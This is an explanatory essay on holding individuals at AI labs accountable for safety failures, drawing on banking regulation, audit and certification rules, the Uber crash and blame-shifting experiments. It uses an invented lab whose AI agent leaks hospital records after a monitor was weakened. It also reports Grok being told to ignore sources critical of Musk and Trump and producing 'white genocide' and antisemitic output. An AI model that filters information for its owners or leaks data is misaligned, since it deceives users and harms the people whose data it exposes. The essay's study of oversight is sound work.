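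Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year to June 2024. He received $5.2 million in cash instead of about $10.7 million, according to Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. The cut was largely symbolic, because his total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly from share awards.

### Who lost pay, and who did not

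| Employer | Who lost pay | Was the cut uniform? | Published findings about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Chief executive and management committee | Mostly, with a larger cut for the chief executive | None |
| ANZ | Mainly the chief executive's role and 14 other senior managers | The lost bonus was, but cuts to long-term awards varied | Brief reasons based on each person's area |
| Credit Suisse | About 1,000 managers on three levels | Within each level | None |

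DBS and ANZ concentrated their pay cuts on people with the power to change how the bank worked. A management committee can spend S$80 million on better systems or order a test of the backup data centre. The 25% tier at Credit Suisse probably included many managers who could do neither. Free-riding is also less of a problem among 10 or 20 executives than across a whole workforce. On this evidence, a shared cut is easiest to defend for a small group whose members can each commission repairs and question one another's decisions.

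None of the three cases is a good test of the collective penalty in the invented lab, which would cut the pay of fifty people, most of them engineers and researchers. DBS cut the pay of its management committee, which probably did not include the employee who misconfigured the network. A lab that copied DBS would cut the pay of the head of deployment and other executives, but not the pay of the engineer who turned down the monitor.

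ANZ dealt with people below the executive team through a separate process. In 2025, 36 current and former senior employees faced a warning, a pay cut, dismissal or another consequence, up from 20 the year before. An internal committee reviews the most serious events and decides who was accountable. The chief executive chairs it, and the chief risk officer, the chief financial officer and the head of human resources are members.

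The executives in all four of those positions received no bonus in 2025. ANZ has rules to limit conflicts of interest. For example, the chief risk officer must approve who leads each review, or the chief executive must do so if the event involves the risk department. Even so, executives who have just lost a bonus over a failure have an obvious reason to find that it began with more junior staff. An AI lab that combined a shared pay cut for its leaders with individual penalties for its engineers would do better to let directors whose own pay was not at stake decide the individual penalties.

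## What does the UK duty to take reasonable steps require, and has it worked?

Directors who decide individual penalties need a test to apply. Since 2016, UK financial regulators have been able to judge senior managers by whether they took the steps that a competent person in the same job would have taken. Parliament wanted this test because, after the 2008 financial crisis, people who had run failed banks could often say that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them about the problem.

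Two regulators apply the test. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

### Writing down who is responsible

Most of the Senior Managers Regime concerns what a firm does before anything goes wrong. A person needs a regulator's approval before taking one of the most senior jobs, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of a large business area. Under the rules in the PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), a bank's chief executive, finance chief and chair must be three different people.

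Each approved manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which describes the parts of the firm they run. The PRA suggests up to 300 words for each responsibility and objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map, which combines the statements with reporting lines, the decisions the board reserves for itself, and the reasons for any shared responsibilities.

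People who share a responsibility are each accountable for all of it. For example, if two people of equal rank run a bank's wholesale division, one concentrating on shares and the other on bonds, each is accountable for the whole division. The PRA may still consider their specialisms when it judges what each should have done about a failure in one of those areas. The exception is responsibility for operations and technology, which a firm can split among up to three people if the split leaves no gaps.

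Conduct rules set basic standards for a wider group of staff and further standards for senior managers. According to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their area effectively, make sure it complies with regulation, and delegate work properly.

To draw up a responsibilities map, the invented lab would have had to decide which executive was responsible for monitoring and which for matching test results to the version released. It may never have considered the second question. But the map would list only senior managers, and the four errors happened a level or two below them.

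### What a regulator must prove

The duty of responsibility is in sections 66A and 66B of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, one for each regulator. To penalise someone under it, the regulator must show that:

1. the person was a senior manager at the time
2. the firm broke a regulatory requirement
3. the manager was responsible for managing an activity in which the firm broke it
4. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

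The firm's breach does not have to be serious, but the regulator must think a penalty appropriate in all the circumstances. A manager can also deny that the firm committed a breach. The FCA accepts that a finding against the firm does not bind a manager who took no part in the case, so the regulator may have to prove the same breach twice.

The treatment of collective decisions matters most for the problem of many hands. The PRA holds each senior manager accountable for their own contribution to a collective decision, within their own responsibilities. A manager therefore can't avoid accountability by saying that the committee decided, but can't be held accountable for everything the committee did.

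Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager. Under a 2013 law, if a firm broke a rule, the responsible manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. The Treasury abandoned this plan in October 2015, five months before the regime began (Kingsley Napley, 2015).

The main worry was recruitment. Mondaq's *Individual accountability* describes fears that some people would refuse senior jobs, and that those who accepted would want more pay or insurance for the risk. A head-hunter quoted in City A.M.'s *Treasury’s U-turn plugs brain drain fears* thought the original plan would "undoubtedly" have put people off joining boards. The Treasury was also preparing to extend the regime from banks to around 60,000 financial firms in total, according to Financier Worldwide's *Senior Managers Regime*, and many of those were much smaller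 than a bank.

Members of the House of Lords disagreed about how much the change mattered. In the November 2015 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015), one speaker argued that managers would face "the same tough underlying conditions". A month later, in another debate published on Parallel Parliament, a critic rejected the government's suggestion that it had changed the process but not the substance.

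The critic had a point, because when evidence is missing, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose nobody recorded whether the head of deployment asked which version the evaluators had tested. The head of deployment keeps the money if the investigator carries the burden, but loses it if the burden is on them, even if they did ask.

A lab writing its own rules could choose something in between. It could require the head of deployment to keep a short record of each release decision, and make them prove they took reasonable steps only if they failed to keep that record. That would keep managers from benefiting from missing records, without making every executive prove their innocence after every failure.

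### Judging the steps

The FCA compares the manager with a competent senior manager in the same position and role, at the same time and in the same circumstances. Its guidance contains 18 considerations, and the PRA has a similar list. Both regulators avoid judging with hindsight. A regulator applying the main considerations to the hospital leak would ask questions like these.

| Consideration | Question for the head of deployment |
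|---|---|
| What the manager knew or should have known | Would a competent person have read the training team's log of the permission fault? |
| Whether the manager questioned the information they received | Did you ask which version the evaluators had tested? |
| Delegation and oversight | Who was supposed to check the monitor's settings, and when did you last ask that person about them? |
| Resources | Did you know that the infrastructure team was short of computing capacity? |
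| Part in a collective decision | Did you read the risk report before the meeting that approved the release? |
| Time in the job and handover | Did your predecessor tell you about the fault? |

A manager who asked sensible questions and received false answers would probably pass the test, even though the agent still leaked the records. This makes the test fairer than holding a named individual strictly accountable. But the result is hard to predict, because the PRA sets no minimum standard that rules out a penalty for managers who meet it.

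Reasonable steps would also be harder to judge at AI labs, where practice is much less settled than in banking. Bankers have decades of shared practice, so an investigator can find out what a competent finance chief normally does. If every lab relied on old test results when it was in a hurry, a head of deployment could truthfully say that competent people in the industry did the same. A lab would do better to write down a few required steps of its own, such as retesting any version that differs from the one in the report.

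### TSB's move to a new computer system

The regulators' best-documented use of a reasonable-steps test concerns a technology failure with many contributors. TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, still used the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted TSB to move to a version of Sabadell's platform, and TSB made the main move over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018.

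The customer data arrived safely, but the new platform did not work properly. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. According to the Bank of England, £29.75 million of this was from the FCA and £18.9 million from the PRA. The fines would have been £69.5 million if TSB had not settled. The bank had also paid customers about £32.7 million in redress, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Managing migration and go live risk* (2023).

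Four months later the PRA penalised one individual, TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), he was responsible for designing and managing the move, and for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the Sabadell technology companies that built and would run the platform. TSB's register of major risks named him as owner of the risk that the move would disrupt service. He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, so he was supervising a supplier he used to run.

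SABIS in turn relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB mostly had no contracts of its own for this work. TSB needed to know that all of them were ready. The crucial assurances came in the last three weeks:

- On 5 April, Abarca received a letter from SABIS expressing confidence in the platform. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS had confirmations from only three of the four suppliers it considered critical.
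- The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April. All but one of the four came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests.
- On 17 April, Abarca signed a statement to the board that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation could be relied upon.
- On 18 April, the board considered a 972-page memorandum recommending the move. SABIS's letter was in an electronic data room but not in the board's papers.

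The PRA found that the suppliers' confirmations partly described what they intended or expected, rather than what they had done. It identified three main failings. Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that had moved early, such as the mobile app and cash machines. He did not get enough assurance about the unfinished work or about how SABIS managed its own suppliers. He also relied on SABIS's letter without investigating or challenging it.

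Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017, and the PRA did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly. Other people might also have stopped the move. The bank's executives ran the programme together, its risk and audit departments gave opinions, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. The duty to supervise outside suppliers was split between Abarca and another senior manager.

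The PRA dealt with the problem of many hands by narrowing its question to what the person responsible for SABIS should have done about SABIS. This resembles Thompson's advice to describe the outcome narrowly. The PRA concluded that Abarca had contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not try to work out what share of it he had caused.

The PRA penalised Abarca under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, not the duty of responsibility. The rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The choice may have made little difference, because the facts the PRA found would probably have met all four conditions of the duty. The PRA's earlier guidance, *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2020), says that breaking a conduct rule requires personal culpability. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action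 under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the findings concerned Abarca's own conduct and left open whether a senior manager could be liable for failings by their staff.

The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15% of his income for the tax year before the breach ended, which was £116,600, then reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. The reduced fine was about 10.5% of that year's income and less than 0.2% of what TSB paid in fines. It came almost exactly five years after the failure. By then, an engineer at an AI lab whose shares vest over four years would own the whole award.

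### Has it changed what managers do?

Regulators have used the regime against individuals much less than many people expected. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote in 2026 that there had been no cases under the duty of responsibility itself in the ten years since it came into force. Macfarlanes reported that 47 investigations into senior managers were open in April 2022, and expected more fines within two years. But the PRA's later fine against Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, was only the second case about reasonable steps under the conduct rules for senior managers, according to A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*.

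Firms rarely report their own senior managers either. The PRA received 16 notices of conduct-rule breaches by senior managers in the four and a half years to October 2020, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*. There were about 7,850 approved roles, or about 490 for each notice. The PRA called the number of notices modest.

The test looks weak as a financial threat, because two fines the size of Abarca's, spread over 7,850 roles, come to about £21 per role. But an investigation can also bring a manager years of worry and large legal bills, and end any prospect of another senior job, so managers may take care to avoid one even if the fine is small. A low number of cases could mean that the threat works well, that cases are too hard to prove, or that regulators prefer to penalise firms.

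Surveys are more favourable. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA's December 2020 evaluation found that senior people were taking more responsibility for their actions and that both firms and the PRA could hold them to account more easily. About 95% of the firms the PRA surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the PRA surveyed 120 firms, less than a tenth of those it regulates.

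The respondents also had reasons to be polite, because their regulator was asking the questions. City A.M.'s *It's a thumbs up from the City* reported that when the consultancy Duff & Phelps surveyed nearly 200 senior finance executives, 55% thought the regime had had a positive impact and 15% a negative one. That is still favourable, but far below the 95% in the regulator's survey. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so politeness may not explain the whole gap.

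None of these surveys measured what managers did. The regime's staggered start would allow a better test, since it covered banks from 2016, insurers from December 2018 and most other financial firms from a year later. A researcher could compare how quickly banks and insurers fixed known problems in 2017, when the regime covered only the banks, though insurers had a milder accountability regime of their own. A useful measure of diffusion of responsibility would be how long problems involving two departments stay open.

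### Care or paperwork?

Critics say that managers facing a reasonable-steps test will produce documents instead of taking care. The TSB case supports this criticism. Its executives signed statements that their departments were ready for the move, and the PRA found that the statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. The 972-page memorandum that board members could read did not include the letter on which that paragraph depended.

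But Abarca had a letter, supplier confirmations and a signed statement, and the PRA penalised him for relying on them. It also held that a bank must oversee a supplier in practice at least as well as the contract promises. A manager who reads the notice carefully should conclude that asking an awkward question is more useful than collecting many confirmations. It is less clear whether many managers conclude this, because investigators also look for minutes and emails, which gives everyone a reason to write more of them.

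The complaint about paperwork is stronger for staff below the senior managers. Under the Certification Regime, firms must confirm every year that employees who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms said this meant thousands of assessments, and several said the certificate had become a formality. Most respondents, many of them firms that pay for the requirement, wanted it removed from the legislation. A small minority argued that it reinforces accountability below the top level.

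The government and the regulators aim to halve the burden of the whole regime. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026), most of the regulators' own changes took effect on 24 April 2026, with others following in July and September. Firms now have up to six months after a significant change to send regulators an updated statement or map. The remaining reforms need a new law. HSF Kramer reports that a bill the government introduced in the Lords in May 2026 would take the Certification Regime out of legislation and let regulators waive prior approval for some senior roles.

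None of the changes the Treasury lists would alter the duty of responsibility. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) still describes the regime as widely regarded as having made firms safer. The reforms therefore aim to fix problems with the documents while keeping the personal duty, which seems reasonable given the thin evidence.

A lab could copy the duty with far fewer documents. It might need one page naming the version tested, the date, the monitor's setting and the executive responsible. It should update the page before each release, because a lab can reorganise its teams several times in six months.

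### From a finding to a pay cut

In the UK, a regulator's fine and an employer's bonus cut are separate decisions. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, faced both after trying to identify a whistleblower. Jones puts Staley's 2018 fine at £1.1 million, but that figure appears to combine the regulators' fine of about £642,000 with the £500,000 that Barclays took from his bonus. Jones also reported that lawyers were surprised by how few sanctions there had been.

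This route can take too long to stop a bonus before it is paid. In October 2025 UK regulators cut the minimum deferral period for bonuses paid to large banks' most senior managers from seven years to four. If a case takes five years, as Abarca's did, a bonus from the year of the failure may already have been paid in full, and the bank would have to claw it back. A lab's board could act sooner because it would not have to wait for a regulator, but it would have less evidence.

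Australia writes the link to pay into law. Its Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. The banks include ANZ, whose executives lost their 2025 bonuses. Senior executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain financial laws and harm to the company's soundness. The company must generally defer at least 40% of their variable pay for at least four years, with an exemption for small amounts. If an executive fails in these duties, the company's pay policy must require a cut in proportion to the failure.

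For an executive with A$2 million of variable pay, at least A$800,000 would be deferred and subject to malus. Australian law does not directly fine an executive who merely fails to take reasonable steps, so the pay cut matters more than it does in Britain. Regulators can also disqualify the executive. But the law lets the company decide what "in proportion" means, so the company still faces the difficulty of measuring each person's part in the failure.

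Executives who share a responsibility are jointly accountable for all of it. Suppose the invented lab made its heads of evaluation and deployment jointly accountable for making sure that the version tested is the version released. Neither could escape accountability because the version number went missing in the other's half of the process. The size of each executive's pay cut should still depend on what that person failed to do, so one who had asked for a retest and been refused would lose less, or nothing.

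This is a promising way to cover a handover between two teams, and it is much narrower than a penalty on all fifty people. But it brings back some diffusion of responsibility, since each executive may assume the other has checked. The lab could reduce this risk by having one executive do the check and the other confirm it, with both accountable for the result.

### When a manager relies on AI

Financial firms already use AI for work that senior managers answer for, such as handling insurance claims and loan applications. On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that UK regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The committee had heard that some managers struggled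 to assess opaque AI tools.

The regulators told the committee that firms did not need a new senior role for AI. Responsibility would usually fall on the head of operations and technology, with the chief risk officer overseeing the controls. Addleshaw Goddard thinks the managers who use the tools in their departments would also be responsible. A single failure could therefore involve several senior managers, each of whom might have expected another to understand the model.

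The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives a hypothetical case in which a manager introduces an AI tool that tested well, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the time a customer waits for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but thinks the point is arguable under the current rules.

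Whether the manager took reasonable steps should depend on what they did after the launch. A manager who checked a sample of decisions every day might have found the failures within a week, while one who looked only at processing times could have missed them for a year. The decision to launch might be equally reasonable in both cases. Taking monitoring into account makes the test useful for AI, because people can usually decide how closely to watch for failures even though nobody can predict them all.

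The duty's standard for delegation is harder to apply to AI agents. The FCA asks whether a manager delegated work to a suitable person with the necessary competence and seniority, and then oversaw it. An AI agent has no seniority, and its competence can change with the next version. The PRA's list of factors for judging reasonable steps, in the text that took effect in April 2026, doesn't mention AI.

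On 27 January the FCA began the Mills Review into the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services. It asked for evidence by 24 February and planned to publish a report later in the year. Guidance for banks would only partly help an AI lab, because a bank's manager can argue that they had no way to inspect the supplier's model. A regulator could fairly expect more from the lab's own executives, who have access to the model, its training records and the people who built it.

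### Extending the test to AI developers

Proposals to make individuals at AI companies responsible have so far been less detailed than the financial rules. In the UK, Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to have a designated AI officer, who would have to ensure that the business used AI safely and ethically. Making one officer responsible for the whole company is much less precise than mapping responsibility to the executives who run its different parts.

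The Treasury Committee wants regulators to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would bring their services to financial firms under regulators' supervision. The duties would fall on the companies, and their executives would not become senior managers under the UK regime.

A full copy of the UK duty would also need more law than these proposals contain. A senior manager can break the duty only if the firm has broken a regulatory requirement, and AI developers have far fewer requirements than banks, which have thousands of pages of them. A lab could instead use its own published safety policy and hold executives responsible for failing to prevent breaches of it. But the executives who faced the penalty might also help to write the policy, and could make it too vague for anyone to break. Any change that weakens the policy should therefore need approval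 from directors whose own pay is not at stake.

Comparable proposals in the US Senate would place the duty on the company. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill would require developers to take care to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would allow claims against a developer that failed to take reasonable care in designing an AI product. Neither bill would make an executive answer for a particular area, as the UK duty does, despite similar wording such as "reasonable care". If the hospital won $20 million under such a law, the lab would pay, and the head of deployment would lose nothing unless the board decided otherwise.

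A duty on the company could still make an individual duty easier to apply, because the board could treat a court's finding that the lab had been careless as the breach that starts its own inquiry. Before such a judgment, though, the lab would have a strong reason not to investigate its executives too openly, because a written finding that the head of deployment failed to take reasonable steps would be very useful to the hospital's lawyers.

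## What happens when one named person answers for the failure?

A lab can avoid arguing about reasonable steps if one person agrees, before a release, to answer for its outcome. For example, the head of deployment in the invented lab could agree to lose $1 million of unvested shares if the agent leaks customer data within a year.

An owner who knows in advance that they will answer for a release can ask more questions or postpone it, but it is too late for either if they learn about the penalty only after something has gone wrong. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people tended to think more self-critically if they knew before making up their minds that they would have to justify a decision to someone whose views they did not know. People who found out afterwards mostly defended what they had already done.

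### What a single owner can change

Naming one owner is expected to help mainly because that person can't assume somebody else will act. In the seizure experiment, students went for help most often when they thought nobody else could hear. First-aid instructors use the same idea when they teach people to point at one person in a crowd and tell that person to call an ambulance.

The financial incentive is also stronger, as long as the owner can influence everyone else's work. A head of deployment might stand to lose $1 million after a serious failure. If the head got all fifty people to take care, and this cut the chance of failure from 30% to 5%, the expected loss would fall by $250,000. If the head could cut the chance by only half a percentage point, like any other employee, the expected loss would fall by $5,000, and the head would still face a 29.5% chance of losing the $1 million.

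The owner needs the authority to postpone the release and order a retest. They also need information, such as the training team's log and the version number missing from the risk report, and enough computing capacity to run the monitor properly. If the lab withholds any of these, it is mostly penalising the owner for bad luck.

Even with all three, the owner could lose $1 million through no fault of their own, and would expect extra pay for taking that risk. The fifty people in the teams would have no money at stake, and might decide that safety is now the head of deployment's job. If they did, naming one owner would make responsibility clearer at the top but more diffuse among everyone else.

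### Auditors who sign their names

The best evidence on naming one responsible person comes from auditing. Regulators in several countries have made audit firms publicly name the engagement partner, who leads the team that checks a company's accounts. Before that, the public might see only the firm's name.

In the UK, audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared companies' accounts before and after the change. Unusual accruals (accounting entries that managers can use to make profits look better) became smaller, and fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target. Auditors qualified their opinions more often, and audit fees rose.

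American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit for reports issued since 31 January 2017. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) first compared companies in the first year of naming with the same companies a year earlier, using 2,203 to 3,226 companies depending on the measure. The accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation after naming began, but auditors seemed more likely to give the wrong opinion on a company's internal controls.

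Some of this might have happened without the rule, so Cunningham and colleagues added two main comparison groups: large companies that had already identified the partner at their annual shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule took effect. Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant change relative to these groups. The exception was that companies' reported earnings reflected bad news sooner, relative to good news.

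| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Where the name appears | The partner signs the audit report | On a separate form, up to 35 days after the report's first filing |
| Change in unusual accruals, against comparison companies | Down by about 4.1% of a company's assets | Somewhere between a fall of 1.9% and a rise of 1.4% |
| Audit fees | Up | Up about 4% against one comparison group, no significant change against the other |
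| Partners' existing risk of lawsuits | Lower | Higher |

The British effect was more than twice the largest improvement consistent with the American data at 95% confidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. American partners still sign only the firm's name, so they may not feel the psychological effect of signing their own. They also already faced lawsuits, inspections and personal sanctions from the US audit regulator, so naming them may have added little pressure.

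A signature can't be the whole explanation, though. The Netherlands also made partners sign, and Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and with British ones, in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the study detected no substantial change in quality. The British rule also took effect during the financial crisis, which disrupted many companies' accounts. Comparing British companies with foreign ones corrects for this only if the crisis affected both in the same way.

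Another American study, *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (2019), reached a more favourable conclusion. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the rule's first year. But they compared that year with the one before, so it is hard to separate the rule's effects from those of other changes.

Naming can also make people too cautious. Auditors sometimes warn that a company may not survive the coming year. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) reports more of these warnings after American firms began naming audit partners, along with more false alarms about companies that survived. A named release owner at a lab might likewise block harmless releases, because they could lose pay over a leak but not over a delay.

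It's hard to say whether an AI lab is more like a British or an American audit firm. Few lab employees face the inspections and personal sanctions that American auditors already faced, so naming one person as responsible might have a larger effect, as in the UK. But an audit partner works to detailed professional standards and leads one team on one set of accounts. A release owner may have to judge the work of four teams in different fields, with much less agreement about what a good check looks like.

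### Executives who certify the accounts

The US applied a similar idea to company executives after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over its disclosures. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

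Researchers have found mixed effects when executives must personally vouch for their company's accounts. In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues reported in 2007 that these companies' share prices hardly reacted, whether or not the executives certified on time. But Beverly Hirtle found in 2006 that shares in bank holding companies rose when their executives certified, which suggests that investors valued the promise more where accounts were hard to understand.

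Share prices measure what investors believed, not whether executives took more care. In 2008, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys examined company accounts instead. They found that companies manipulated accruals less after the Act but altered their reported profits more through real business decisions, such as offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also introduced audits of internal controls and a new audit regulator, so certification may not have caused either change. A lab should still expect a similar shift. An owner who loses pay only for data leaks might move people away from preventing other harms.

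Because the criminal penalty depends on what the executive knew, a chief executive can try to blame subordinates. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005. Many companies also ask lower managers to sign certificates before the chief executive signs. These certificates can reveal problems, but they also make it easier for the chief executive to blame the managers who signed them.

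One part of the Act comes much closer to holding named individuals strictly accountable. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the SEC can recover the chief executive's and finance chief's bonuses and share profits from the following year, even if the misconduct was someone else's. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. Congress wrote the two job titles into the law, so a company can't substitute someone more junior.

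### Blaming the nearest human

The main objection to naming one person is that it produces scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one version of this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in the same way, even though they had little control over what the system did. This limits the damage to the reputation of the technology and the company that built it.

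On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was that Vasquez was looking at a phone instead of watching the road.

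The investigators also found serious failures at Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. It had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the video that would have shown whether drivers were paying attention. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and too little protection against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture.

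Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez failed in a clear duty to watch the road, but as a driver she had no power to restore the second crew member or turn the emergency braking back on. People are also bad at watching a machine that almost never needs intervention, so the company should have planned for lapses of attention.

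The engineer who approved forty AI-written changes in an afternoon is in a similar position. If the invented lab named that engineer as the owner of the monitor's settings, it would have one person to penalise but would not have fixed anything.

### Passing blame to someone with less power

People may delegate a decision partly to avoid blame for it. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), using a game for groups of four. The first player could give everyone five points, or give nine each to themselves and a second player and one each to the other two. The first player could also leave this choice to the second player. One of the two people who stood to lose could then pay to take points away from the others.

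Most of the punishment went to whichever player chose the unfair split. This held even when the first player had delegated the choice to the second, although the first had allowed the unfair split to happen and gained just as much from it. First players also delegated much more often when the losers could punish than when they could not, which suggests that many delegated to escape punishment, not only because they disliked making the choice.

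In a follow-up experiment, Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman (2013) gave the second player only unfair options to choose from. First players who used this powerless intermediary were still punished less than those who acted directly. Participants in both experiments could see who had chosen what. Outsiders usually cannot see this after a safety failure, so blame may be even easier to shift at an AI lab. But a board has more time to think than a player who has just lost four points, which could make blame harder to shift.

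A lab could reproduce the game without meaning to. The chief executive might set a release date, leave the evaluation team too little time to retest, and let the head of deployment make the final decision. If the board then penalised only the head of deployment, the chief executive would have avoided both the final decision and the penalty.

Naming someone senior in advance limits this kind of scapegoating. The lab can't wait until after a failure to pick whoever is easiest to lose. A senior person also has more power to demand time, staff and information before accepting the role. For example, they could insist on the right to postpone any release, and on a written record if the chief executive overrules them.

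Naming one person is only a partial answer, because a lab could give an impressive title to someone with no real power. One useful check is whether the named person has ever delayed a release that the chief executive wanted. The lab could also still dismiss an engineer, so the named executive should have no part in decisions about penalties for junior staff.

### Blame and dismissal at AI labs

xAI's public statements in 2025 are examples of blaming someone after a failure. In February, users discovered that the company had told its chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture.

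Three months later Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This time xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which it said had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, have a team monitor Grok around the clock, and add checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review. The company did not name anyone or mention a pay penalty in either statement.

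Both explanations may be accurate. But if one person could change Grok's instructions in February and someone could do it again in May, identifying the first employee had not solved the problem. If xAI had made a named executive responsible for the instructions in February, that executive would have had a strong reason to fix the review process before May. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, xAI attributed them to a code update rather than an individual.

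OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in 2026, and the two sides disagree about why. The researchers made their dismissals public in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

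Neither side describes the dismissals as a penalty for the Hugging Face breach, but they are connected to it through METR, which investigated the breach. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. The letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not publish details of the violations.

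Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell who is right. A lab has legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, and a person can both break a confidentiality rule and annoy managers by raising concerns. For a scheme with a named owner, the effect on colleagues matters whichever account is true. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If that has happened, an executive who answers for safety failures would hear about fewer problems in time to fix them.

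Dismissal can also cost an employee far more than a bonus cut, because it usually means losing all unvested shares. If a lab limits pay penalties but lets a manager dismiss staff without independent review, its largest financial penalty is almost uncontrolled. The lab could require directors whose own pay is not at stake to review the dismissal of anyone who recently reported a safety concern.

### When the owner has already left

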